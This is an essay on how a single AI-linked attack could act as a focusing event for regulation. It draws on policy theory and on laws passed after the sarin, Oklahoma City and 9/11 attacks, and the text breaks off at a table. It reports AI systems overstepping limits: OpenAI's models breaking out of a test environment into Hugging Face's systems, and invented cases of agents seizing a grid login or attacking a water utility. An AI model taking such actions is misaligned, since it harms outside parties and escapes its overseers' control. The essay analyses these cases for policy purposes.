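# How a Single AI-Linked Attack Could Reshape Regulation, and How to Prepare for It

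## What a focusing event is, and what counts as an AI-linked attack

Some of the largest changes in public-safety law have followed a single shocking event. When reporters link an AI system to an attack, the people who write and apply laws need to judge whether the event will change the law, and how. Legislative staff need some answer before the first bills appear, and regulators and AI companies need one because a committee may soon ask for their records. Much of the answer depends on how long the attack holds attention and what the AI system did, and nobody knows either the morning after the attack.

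Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how events draw public attention. The role of the AI system is a newer question, and public debate about it tends to lump very different things together.

### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked on health care and transportation policy to learn why government takes up some issues and not others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that three kinds of activity, which he called streams, run at the same time and mostly independently of one another.

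The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to address. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists work on proposals. The politics stream consists of which party holds power, what interest groups want, and the national mood, meaning what elected officials believe the public prefers. A finished proposal can go unused for a decade because nobody connects it to a pressing problem, and legislators can be unwilling to consider even an acute problem.

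Occasionally a policy window opens, a limited period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of becoming law. Someone still has to connect the proposal to a problem, which Kingdon's followers call coupling. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the "policy entrepreneurs" who do this as people who put considerable time, energy and resources into change, and who succeed by showing a connection between the solution they already favour and a problem in the news.

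Suppose a legislative aide has spent four years on a bill that would make AI companies keep records of dangerous requests. The bill is ready, but the problem looks hypothetical and no committee chair gains anything by scheduling a hearing. Then an attacker turns out to have used a chatbot. The problem is now on every front page, party leaders want something to vote on, and the aide's bill is already written. The aide spends the next few weeks persuading colleagues that the bill answers the attack, though it may have very little to do with it.

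Kingdon's account helps more with checking whether there is a finished proposal and who in power wants it than with estimating odds. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the framework has trouble explaining why policy often stays the same for long periods. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered one explanation in 1993. They argued that a settled group of insiders can control both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it, until something disrupts this arrangement.

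### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly caught on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and disaster policy researchers still treat his definition as the standard. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) give the full definition in *During Disaster*. A focusing event is sudden, relatively rare, and either causes harm or reveals that harm could come. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

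The last condition matters a lot because officials or companies that learn of a problem months before anyone else have time to contain it, fix it quietly or prepare an explanation, and they lose that time when everyone finds out at once.

Birkland's full term is *potential* focusing event, because an event's features do not settle how much attention it will command. Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that nobody can say how "focal" an event was until its effects have appeared, and he looked for them over the following two years. He argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create policy by themselves. The publisher's summary of Birkland (1997), *After Disaster*, contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a fourteen-year logjam over oil-spill legislation in Congress, with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant,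 where the damage was hard to see, opinion was already polarised and the results were less concrete. Size, framing and the state of existing law all affect what follows an event. On the morning after an attack, we can therefore call it only a potential focusing event.

A slow-building problem instead gets onto the agenda when people notice what Kingdon called indicators, such as case counts, crime rates or prices, worsening over months or years. Birkland's example was the bird flu of 2005, which experts could watch coming. An AI equivalent would be voice-cloning fraud that rises a little every quarter. The total harm might exceed that of any single attack, but no particular day would force a minister to respond publicly.

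The line between the two is blurry. DeLeo and colleagues point out that swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 escalated so fast that they affected government much as a sudden disaster does. They also argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* instead calls the pandemic a prime example of one. The dispute matters for AI because some kinds of attack, most obviously cyberattacks, may worsen gradually. If each is slightly worse than the last, no single attack may ever count as the focusing event.

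### Warning shots

People who work on AI risk use a different term, "warning shot", for a harmful but survivable AI event that makes people take larger AI risks more seriously. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's use in this field to a 2019 article by Paul Christiano. Some writers count any AI-caused event that inspires concern, while others require disastrous consequences such as mass death. *Warning shot*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, reserves the term for a global catastrophe and suggests "warning sign" for anything that merely raises concern. A LessWrong forum thread, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, requires that the event change the views of more than half of the relevant people who had been dismissing existential risk from AI. One participant objected that by this standard even COVID-19 would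 probably not count as a warning shot about pandemics.

These definitions all depend on what people believe, whereas Birkland's criteria describe the event itself: how sudden and rare it was, who was hurt, and who knew about it when. An event is a warning shot because of what people conclude from it about something worse that has not happened yet.

An event can be a focusing event without being a warning shot about AI, or the reverse. A shooting by a man who had used a chatbot to look up bus times might transform the debate on gun law without changing anyone's mind about advanced AI. Engineers might also catch an AI system breaking out of a test before it does any damage. That could alarm every researcher in the company, but the public might not hear about it until months later, if ever. It would be a warning shot in the broad sense but not a focusing event under Birkland's definition, which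 requires the public and policymakers to learn of the event at about the same time.

The two terms also differ in whether the direction of the response matters. A focusing event can lead to any kind of law. The 2026 LessWrong essay *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which argues for halting the race to more capable AI, counts a warning shot as successful only if it provokes hostility to further AI development. It forecasts that governments would most likely respond to an AI-driven attack on critical infrastructure by putting more AI into defence. A legislature that did so would be reacting strongly to a focusing event, but the warning shot would still have failed by the essay's criteria.

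In practice, people call an incident a warning shot before they know how others will react. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within days, Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reported that many were calling the incident a warning shot, although its immediate consequences were limited. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a warning shot "for us and for the world". People who use the phrase that early are predicting how others will respond, or pleading with them to respond.

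### Four levels of involvement

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that how an AI event is defined affects which events people monitor, report and investigate, and that in regulation the definition also determines who has what obligations to whom. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes cases where AI systems caused or nearly caused real-world harm. Recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to particular harms.

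The term AI-linked attack is broader than either and covers any attack in which an AI system is *reported* to have played any part. The definition is this broad because politicians respond to what they and their voters believe happened. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* even says that, for a political reaction, it is "not critical that AI was actually responsible". That seems right about whether lawmakers will act, but whether their law would have prevented anything depends on what the system really did. A single label doesn't capture that, so it helps to separate four levels of involvement.

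| Level | What the AI system does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental use | Answers ordinary questions that a map or search engine would answer as well | A man who plans to drive a van into a street market asks a chatbot when the market opens and where he can park. |
| Material help | Gives the attacker an ability he lacked, or could have got only with much more time or money | Two extortionists who cannot program get working malicious software from a coding assistant and lock a hospital's patient records. |
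| Execution under human direction | Carries out the attack itself, against a target that a person chose | A woman tells an AI agent, a program that takes many steps on its own towards a goal, to get into a town's water utility and stop the pumps. It does so overnight. |
| Action nobody intended | Does harm that no person asked for | A warehouse firm tells its agents to cut the electricity bill. They get hold of a login at the grid operator, and a district loses power. |

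Whether an AI system materially helped an attacker or was only used incidentally depends on the attacker as well as on the system's answer. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more this person could do with the AI system than with the other means available. A paragraph of chemistry that a professional would find trivial might be the missing piece for a beginner, so a transcript alone is rarely enough to distinguish material help from incidental use.

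Material help differs from execution in who performs the steps. If the extortionists take the software and run the attack themselves, the AI gave material help. If they name the hospital and the agent does the rest, the agent executed the attack under their direction.

Execution and action nobody intended are the two categories most likely to be confused. Someone always starts the system, so the distinction depends on whether a person chose the target or the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deliberately set its models to hacking exercises, inside what it meant to be an isolated environment, but nobody had chosen the target. OpenAI called this "dangerous actions that no human directed". This looks like an attack to the victim, though some readers will object that it isn't one because there is no attacker. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models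 were responsible.

The evidence needed to put a case in the right row may be missing in the first days, so investigators may have to move it later. The classification matters because a law that fits one row can be useless in another. Requiring chatbots to refuse dangerous requests might have stopped the extortionists, but it would not have helped in the van case, because questions about parking aren't dangerous, or in the warehouse case, because nobody made a dangerous request.

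### Five questions to ask of any case

Governments have responded to attacks in very different ways, and people who argue by analogy ("look what happened after 9/11") usually pick whichever feature suits them. Asking the same five questions about every case makes it harder to be selective.

1. What was passed, and how fast? The count runs from the day of the attack to the day a measure became law, since announcements and bills are cheap. Speed is itself something the two sides fight over. Birkland observes that advocates of change try to use the opening while it lasts, and that their opponents try to slow things down until the costs of acting become visible. "Nothing" is a possible answer, too. School shootings, as DeLeo and colleagues note, regularly seize attention and often lead to no change in policy.

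2. Had it been drafted before? Advocates will often argue that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less harm, had government adopted their idea earlier. A pre-drafted measure is not bad for being old. The legislation that the Exxon Valdez spill set free had been stuck for years, and it was about oil spills. There is more reason to worry when the old text was written for some other purpose and its sponsors have only changed the speech that introduces it.

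3. Did it address the cause of the attack? A new law does not show that anyone learned anything. Many post-disaster measures, DeLeo and colleagues write, simply send more money to existing institutions without examining whether existing policy worked. Some do worse. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that the reorganisation after 9/11 weakened the United States' ability to deal with natural disasters, though little about the attacks had suggested that emergency management was the problem. For AI-linked attacks, this is where the level of involvement comes in.

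4. Whom else did it affect? Few people involved in an attack are ever subject to the law that follows it; almost everyone subject to that law had no part in the attack. With AI the definitions decide how large that group is. A duty that covers any system "used in connection with" a crime would reach the maker of the chatbot that gave the market's opening hours, along with every small firm that builds on the same model.

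5. Did it last? The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public concern leaps up in "alarmed discovery" of a problem and then sinks as people see what solving it would cost. Birkland thinks events can nonetheless leave lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. A law may expire under a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It may also stay on the books while its budget and enforcement disappear, or go on being renewed long after the reason for it has gone, so the date of repeal is only part of the answer.

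## What Japan and the United States passed after the Tokyo sarin attack and the Oklahoma City bombing

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, used sharpened umbrellas to pierce bags of the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains at rush hour. The group's leader, Asahara Shoko, hoped the attack would head off a police raid. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in its account *地下鉄サリン事件* ("The Subway Sarin Incident"), counts 13 people killed and more than 5,800 injured, and a fourteenth victim who died of the after-effects in 2020. On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh, a former US soldier who hated the federal government, set off a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people.

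Both attacks easily meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and both changed the law. Japan's parliament, the Diet, outlawed sarin within weeks and later passed a law on religious bodies that had little to do with the weapon. The US Congress took a year to pass a large act whose best-known chapter restricts prisoners' appeals. Federal rules on selling the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bomb were still unfinished in 2024.

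### Two chemical laws in a month

Until the spring of 1995, making a chemical weapon was not in itself a crime in Japan. Smith (1995) points out in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Tool for Combating Chemical Terrorism* that many other countries had the same gap. Victor Sidel, a physician whose commentary appeared beside Smith's, argued that earlier suspected uses of sarin could have prompted intensive investigations, but that these were hard to mount without a ban on production. Sarin had already killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, and the police wrongly suspected a resident.

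After the sarin attack, Japanese legislators could draw on an existing treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, requires member states to make it a crime to produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Japan had signed it but not yet ratified it. According to *Chemical Weapons*, a history page from Japan's industry ministry (METI), the country enacted its Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law on 5 April, sixteen days after the attack. The controls on sarin took effect on 5 May, two years before the treaty came into force, because the government wanted to prevent another such attack.

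The Diet passed a second law on 19 April, a few hours before the Oklahoma City bomb went off. It bans the manufacture, import, possession and release of sarin and similar substances. Japanese Law Translation, a government website, lists it as the *Act on Prevention of Bodily Harm by Sarin and Similar Substances* (1995).

Of the laws passed after the two attacks, the Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law comes closest to a good answer on all five questions. It implements a treaty that negotiators had spent years on, and it covers the weapon Aum used. Most of its burden falls on companies that handle the listed chemicals, because they must file declarations and accept inspections. Both this law and the sarin law are still in force.

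The missing offence may not explain how Aum got so far. In November 1989 its members murdered Sakamoto Tsutsumi, a lawyer for worried parents of followers, along with his wife and son, and police needed no new law to investigate the murders. Smith expected the treaty to work only alongside better policing and intelligence.

### A court dissolves Aum

The most damaging blow to Aum came under an existing law, the Religious Corporations Law of 1951, which lets a court dissolve a religious corporation that has clearly broken the law and seriously harmed the public. The governor of Tokyo and the public prosecutor applied for a dissolution order at the end of June 1995, and the Tokyo District Court granted it on 30 October. Okudaira, in *Current Controversies on the Control of Religious Organizations in Japan*, notes that earlier dissolutions had concerned bodies that had stopped functioning. This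 was the first case in which judges had to weigh a group's wrongdoing against religious freedom. The Supreme Court upheld the order on 30 January 1996.

Dissolution did not ban Aum, although many people thought it had. Mullins explains in *The Political and Legal Response to Aum-Related Violence in Japan* that members remained free to worship together and run businesses. The group lost its legal status, its tax advantages and, through the liquidation and bankruptcy that followed, its property. By July 1996, 2,331 people had filed claims against it totaling more than ¥10 billion.

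Okudaira was too optimistic in 1996 in thinking that Aum Shinrikyo's influence had rapidly dissipated. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes a group that still recruits young people without telling them its name, and whose main faction still preached absolute devotion to Asahara after his execution in 2018.

### The December revision and Soka Gakkai

In April 1995 the Japanese government announced that it was considering amending the Religious Corporations Law. Most observers expected this to take three years or more, since religious groups had blocked the last serious attempt, in 1958. The Diet passed the amendments on 8 December 1995.

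Mullins lists four changes. Any religious corporation active in more than one prefecture is now overseen by the Ministry of Education instead of a local governor. Every corporation must send the authorities a yearly report on its officers, assets and accounts. Previously, it only had to keep these records in its office. Members and others with a legitimate interest may read the records. Officials may also question a group when they suspect certain breaches, though they need its consent to enter the premises.

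These measures probably would not have stopped the sarin attack. Okudaira judged their connection with Aum "extremely limited". *Major Legislation*, a survey of 1995 statutes in a Waseda University law bulletin, doubts that defects in the old law caused the crimes. It also says the procedure for questioning a group is too slow to be much use.

Scholars who have studied the revision explain it largely by party politics, and Klein (2012), in *Twice Bitten, Once Shy*, gives the fullest account. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had governed Japan for 38 years when a coalition ousted it in 1993. The coalition included Komeito, a party founded by Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist movement and the country's largest new religion. The LDP returned to office in 1994 with the help of its old Socialist opponents, and much of Komeito merged into a new opposition party, the New Frontier Party. In the upper-house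 election of July 1995, the New Frontier Party won about 12.5 million proportional votes to the LDP's 11.1 million. Klein infers from the results of neighbouring elections that more than half of the New Frontier Party's votes came through Soka Gakkai.

After that election the LDP's interest in religious law grew sharply. According to a Catholic newspaper commentary translated in *Living in a Post-Aum World* (Kisala 1996), the ministry's advisory council did not intend in April to revise the law, but favoured revision from July. In August the LDP made the leader of its anti-Gakkai camp education minister. During the Diet debate, the LDP demanded that Soka Gakkai's honorary president, Ikeda Daisaku, testify in person. The New Frontier Party fought this so hard that it looked like the Soka Gakkai party, as the LDP said it was. The two sides settled for testimony from the movement's president,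 Akiya Einosuke.

The election can't fully explain the reform, since the education minister, an LDP member, was already calling for it in early April. By June the council's chairman had handed the work to a subcommittee made up only of supporters. A newspaper poll that month found 85 per cent of the public in favour. Seven of the council's fifteen members later signed a letter protesting at how the ministry had produced the final report.

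The LDP's next move is better evidence of its motive. Some of its politicians drafted a "basic law" on religion that in its radical form would have effectively outlawed Komeito. The party dropped the idea in January 1996, according to Klein because nobody could plausibly present the bill as a response to Aum, and because it would also have stopped politicians from visiting Shinto shrines that mattered to the LDP's own voters. Inoue Nobutaka, a scholar of religion, had already written in *Revised Religious Corporations Law*, published in Religion in Modern Asia Newsletter, that the revision's original purpose was diluted in favour of restricting religious groups in politics and checking their finances.

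Mullins shares this view of the politicians' motives but still thinks the amendments were reasonable. Religious corporations enjoy tax privileges because they are supposed to serve the public. In October 1995, the tax agency said that 321 of the 381 it had examined had failed to report required information. Lawyers and consumer centres had received 16,575 complaints about high-pressure fundraising between 1987 and 1994. The amendments could have a decent purpose even though the government had used a bad pretext, telling voters that they would prevent another Aum.

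The revision applied to all of Japan's roughly 185,000 religious corporations. The Catholic bishops' peace commission and the National Council of Churches warned that it could strengthen state control. This was a serious charge because the government had imprisoned believers in the 1930s and 1940s. The central organisation of Shinto shrines supported the bill, but its secretary-general objected to any suggestion that 80,000 law-abiding shrines should carry a heavier burden because of Aum.

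In practice the burden was light. Religious corporations first had to file their reports in July 1998, and two months after the deadline only about 40 per cent had done so. Officials imposed no noteworthy penalties. Tokyo had four officials to handle more than 6,300 corporations. Klein concludes that religious groups could not stop the law but could influence how officials carried it out once the public had lost interest.

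The questioning power then went unused for 27 years. In November 2022, after a man with a grievance against the Unification Church assassinated the former prime minister Abe Shinzo, the Ministry of Education used it for the first time, on that church. The Tokyo District Court ordered the church's dissolution in March 2025. The church had topped the list of complaints that Mullins cited in defence of the revision. The provision would have done nothing about sarin, but it proved useful against fundraising abuses.

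### The law Japan did not use, and the one it wrote instead

Some officials wanted to go further than dissolution and prohibit Aum altogether under the Subversive Activities Prevention Act of 1952, an anti-communist law that no government had ever applied to an organisation. Once an order under the act takes effect, members may not do anything on the group's behalf, including recruiting, raising money and publishing its teachings.

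Opinion on whether to apply the 1952 act did not follow the usual political lines. Okudaira reports that the New Frontier Party urged the government to use the act, the harshest tool available, because that would leave the Religious Corporations Law, and hence Soka Gakkai, untouched. Prime Minister Murayama Tomiichi came from the Socialist Party, which had been especially vocal against the act. He first refused to apply it, then said that the legal authorities should decide. More than 80 per cent of the public reportedly wanted it applied, although few people can have known what was in it.

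The act sets two main tests. The group must have committed violence for political ends, and there must be a clear danger that it will do so again. A security agency gathers the evidence and holds hearings, and then a separate commission decides. The hearings began in January 1996, and in July the agency asked for an order against Aum. Critics argued that Aum had killed to keep the police away rather than for political ends, and that a bankrupt group whose leaders were in jail posed little danger. Some also suspected the agency of trying to justify its existence, since it had shrunk from 2,000 staff to 1,750 and had lost much of its purpose when the Cold War ended. On 31 January 1997 the commission unanimously refused, citing insufficient evidence of future danger.

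The commission's independence mattered a great deal. The public favoured an order, the prime minister had acquiesced and the agency stood to benefit, but the commission still had to find proof.

Aum went on operating, and residents in several places tried to keep its members out. In December 1999 the Diet passed a law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. It allows the same commission to place such a group under surveillance for up to three years at a time. The group must then report its members and assets every three months, and officials may inspect its buildings. The law excludes killings that had ended more than ten years before it took effect, which left Aum as the obvious target. A companion law helped direct the group's assets to its victims.

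The 1999 law must be reviewed every five years but has no expiry date. Each surveillance order lapses unless the commission renews it, which it has done every time, most recently in January 2024. The law grants milder powers than the 1952 act and applies to only one kind of organisation.

### What Washington did about Tokyo

The subway attack shocked American officials for two reasons, according to two former White House aides whose account *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) draws on. Nobody in the administration had heard of Aum, and the attack overturned the standard assumption that terrorists might want chemical or nuclear weapons for bargaining but would not use them.

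On 21 June 1995, President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39, which set US policy on terrorism and bound federal agencies without a vote in Congress. It gave the highest priority to detecting, preventing and coping with terrorist use of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It put the FBI in charge of responding to a threat or attack, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of dealing with the consequences for the public. Clinton signed it two months after the Oklahoma City bombing, so the Tokyo attack alone does not explain it.

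The Tokyo attack's influence on Congress is easier to trace. A Senate subcommittee held two days of hearings on Aum in October and November 1995, at which Senator Sam Nunn said that the attack "signals the world has entered into a new era". In 1996 Nunn and two Republican colleagues, Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici, attached a programme to the annual defence bill, which Clinton signed on 23 September. The Defense Department was to train firefighters, police and medical staff to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and it chose the 120 largest cities for the training. The programme also extended work that Nunn and Lugar had begun in 1991 to secure weapons in the former Soviet Union. This fitted reasonably well, because the hearings had dwelt on Aum's buying trips to Russia.

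The training could not have stopped Aum and was not designed to. It imposed no duties on the public and gave money and equipment to local services, which helps explain why few people opposed it. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, complained that the Defense Department had picked cities by population without assessing which were at risk. David Rapoport, a scholar of terrorism, argued in 1999 that the emphasis on unconventional weapons was a wasteful mistake. Reader writes that such sceptics were a marginalised minority while billions of dollars went into preparations between 1998 and 2001.

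The United States took longer than Japan to approve the treaty. On the second anniversary of the Tokyo attack, Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, reminded the Senate that the Diet had approved it within a month of the attack. The Senate gave its consent in April 1997, five days before the treaty came into force.

### The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act

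Clinton signed the main American response to the Oklahoma City bombing, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, on 24 April 1996, a year and five days after the attack. Bills on both subjects in its title predated the bombing. Clinton had sent Congress a counterterrorism bill in February 1995, with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing in mind. That same month, ten weeks before the Oklahoma City bombing, the House had passed a separate bill called the Effective Death Penalty Act.

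That second bill concerned habeas corpus, the procedure prisoners use to ask a court to rule their detention unlawful. Prisoners convicted in state courts use it to ask a federal judge whether their trial violated the Constitution. Conservatives had complained for years that death-row prisoners dragged out their cases by filing repeated petitions. A committee led by the retired Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell had proposed deadlines in 1989, and several attempts at legislation had failed.

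The 1996 act gave prisoners one year to file a petition, counted in most cases from the end of their ordinary appeals. A second petition needs permission from an appeals court. Once a state court has decided a constitutional question, a federal judge can now grant relief only if the decision was contrary to clearly established Supreme Court rulings, applied them unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts, rather than whenever the decision was wrong.

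Supporters, among them relatives of the Oklahoma City victims, argued that decades of appeals should not delay McVeigh's execution. But a federal court tried him, so the rule on deferring to state courts did not apply to him. The one-year limit did cover federal prisoners. He abandoned his remaining appeals, and the government executed him in June 2001.

The act has affected thousands of people with no connection to terrorism. A 2007 study of federal district courts led by the law professor Nancy King found that, in a sample of petitions from state prisoners not sentenced to death, judges had dismissed about a fifth for being filed too late. The act also took away many immigrants' chance to ask for relief from deportation after a criminal conviction. When Clinton signed it, he said he trusted the courts to preserve independent review, which suggests that he had doubts about the text. The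 limits on appeals have no sunset clause, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules on repeat petitions in June 1996.

Much of the antiterrorism half of the act dealt with foreigners. It created the official list of foreign terrorist organisations and made it a crime to fund them. These provisions fit the early suspicion that the bombers came from the Middle East, but McVeigh was born in New York State. The act also tightened control over shipments of dangerous germs, but it ordered only a study of the bomb's main ingredient.

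### The fertiliser

McVeigh's accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought two tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser from a Kansas farm cooperative on two visits in autumn 1994, using the name Mike Havens. The cooperative did not have to check his identity. Ammonium nitrate is a cheap source of nitrogen for crops, but it becomes a powerful explosive when mixed with fuel.

The study that Congress ordered appeared in 1998. It found no additive that would reliably stop the fertiliser from exploding and still leave it useful to farmers, so the main option left was to control sales. Congress did not take up that option until December 2007, when it put the Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate provisions in a huge spending bill. Sellers and buyers would have to register with the Department of Homeland Security, which would check their names against the terrorist watchlist. Sellers would keep records of each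 sale for two years and report thefts within a day.

This suited the way Nichols had bought the material, although a determined buyer could have sent somebody with a clean record. It needed detailed rules to take effect, and Congress gave the department one year to finish them. The department asked for comments in 2008 and published a draft in 2011, covering sales of 25 pounds or more. In April 2013 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing fifteen people and bringing the chemical back into the news. The department asked for comments again in 2019, but there was still no final rule in 2024, nearly thirty years after the bombing. A separate programme required security plans at sites holding large stocks of dangerous chemicals, including ammonium nitrate, but Congress let its authority lapse in July 2023.

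Sarin was much easier to legislate against than ammonium nitrate. It has almost no legitimate users, so hardly anyone had a reason to slow a ban. Thousands of ammonium nitrate dealers and farmers would have had to register, and they had many years to object. The broad measures of 1995 and 1996 also passed despite organised resistance, but prisoners have little political weight and Soka Gakkai's opponents already held a majority. Weak opposition seems to have mattered more than narrow scope, since the 1999 law on Aum was narrow and still took more than four years, partly because the government first focused on the 1952 act.

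A general-purpose AI system is far more like fertiliser than sarin, because almost everyone who uses one has an ordinary reason to. A rule on access would therefore burden millions of people and give them and the companies that serve them cause to resist it. A legislature could plausibly take only weeks to ban a few purposes that no honest user has, such as helping to make a nerve agent. Enforcing the ban would be harder, because someone would have to work out how to tell those requests from a chemistry student's.

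## What the United States passed after 9/11 and the anthrax letters

After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress took a year to pass one large act. On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners and killed 2,977 people. Congress authorised a war three days later and was still passing laws in response at the end of 2004. A week after the attacks, someone began mailing anthrax spores, first to news organisations and then to two senators. The letters made 22 people ill, and five of them died.

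| Signed | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2001 | Authorization for Use of Military Force | Let the president use force against those behind the attacks and anyone who harboured them |
| 26 October 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | Widened surveillance, information sharing and controls on money laundering |
| 19 November 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Put airport screening in federal hands under a new agency, the TSA |
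| 12 June 2002 | Bioterrorism Act | Made everyone who held listed pathogens notify the government |
| 16 October 2002 | Iraq resolution | Authorised war against Iraq |
| 25 November 2002 | Homeland Security Act | Merged 22 federal organisations into one department |
| 17 December 2004 | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | Put a single director over the intelligence agencies |

The first law is the shortest, with an operative sentence of sixty words. It passed the Senate 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1. It authorizes force against whoever the president determines planned, committed or aided the attacks, and it has no expiry date. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on it to fight Islamic State, which by then was at war with al-Qaeda.

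### Powers the agencies had already asked for

According to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), the Bush administration proposed its surveillance legislation eight days after the attacks. The House passed the final text by 357 votes to 66 on 24 October, and the Senate by 98 to 1 the next day. Congress largely skipped the usual hearings and committee drafting. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved its own version, but House leaders replaced it overnight with one closer to the Senate's.

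Officials could move this fast because they had asked for many of the powers before. Criminal investigators had been able to get roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, since 1986. After the Oklahoma City bombing, President Clinton asked Congress to loosen the rules for these wiretaps, but the House refused. Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act extended them to intelligence investigations. In 2000 the Clinton administration had also wanted the court orders used to record which numbers a phone calls to cover the internet, and the 2001 act made that change. Senator Carl Levin had introduced a bill against money laundering through foreign banks in August 2001, five weeks before the attacks, and much of it went into the act.

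Officials had wanted most of these powers for ordinary crime as well, so the attacks explain the timing of the laws better than their content. That does not make the powers bad, since terrorists do change phones and al-Qaeda did move money through banks.

Members of Congress who were uneasy about the act, including the Republican House majority leader, Dick Armey, won one concession. Sixteen of the surveillance provisions would expire on 31 December 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

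### What the new sharing rules fixed

Some of the act did address a known failure. Before the attacks, the FBI's intelligence agents and criminal investigators kept much of their information from each other, partly because of legal limits on using intelligence wiretaps to build prosecutions. In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. A criminal investigator asked to join the search, but colleagues told him the rules forbade it.

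The PATRIOT Act let investigators share wiretap and grand-jury material, and it allowed intelligence surveillance even when prosecution was one of its aims. A special appeals court upheld the change in November 2002. The 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the attacks, found that the FBI staff had misread the old rules and that the agent could have joined the search. A memo explaining those rules might have achieved part of what the statute did.

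Zacarias Moussaoui's case is similar. FBI agents detained him on an immigration charge in August 2001, suspecting that he planned an attack with airliners, and wanted to search his laptop. The FBI decided it could not show that he was working for a foreign power, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act then required, so it did not apply to the court (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the FISA Provisions That Expired*). In 2004 Congress passed a "lone wolf" provision, which removed the need to show such a link for foreigners engaged in international terrorism. Critics argued that existing law would have allowed the search. As of September 2009, the Justice Department had never used the provision.

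### How section 215 came to cover everyone's phone calls

Before the attacks, the FBI could ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance requests in secret, for records from only four kinds of business: carriers such as airlines, hotels, storage firms and vehicle-hire companies. It needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI demand "any tangible things" from anybody, and required it only to specify that it wanted them for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Librarians objected so strongly that people called section 215 the library provision, although its text did not mention libraries.

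In March 2006 Congress tried to tighten the standard by requiring the FBI to give reasonable grounds to believe that the records it sought were relevant to an investigation. Eleven weeks later the surveillance court accepted that nearly all the calling records of certain American phone companies were relevant.

Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting these records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. When the government later sought the court's approval, it argued that analysts needed the records of all calls because they could not know beforehand which ones would lead to a terrorist. Under the order, phone companies handed over new records every day, showing who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

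An analyst began with a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number that had been in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of that last group. If each phone had been in touch with 100 others, three steps would reach about a million phones. The NSA kept the records for five years.

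The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that Medine chaired, then examined it. The board gave four reasons why section 215 did not authorise the programme:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
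- Calling every record in the country "relevant" emptied the word of meaning.
- The companies had to supply new records daily, whereas the law concerned records they already held.
- The law let the FBI obtain records, and the NSA was collecting them.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also held that section 215 did not authorise the collection.

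Congress's later fix offers better wording than "relevant" for a power to demand chatbot records after an AI-linked attack, though drafters will be tempted to reuse that word. Since 2015, an order has had to be based on a specific person, account, address, device or similar identifier, and naming a whole state or a phone company is not enough.

### Nine extensions and a lapse

The sunset clauses should have given Congress regular chances to catch this. According to Liu, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent in 2006. The other two, Section 215 and roving wiretaps, kept expiry dates, as did the lone-wolf provision added in 2004.

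| Congress acted | New expiry date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
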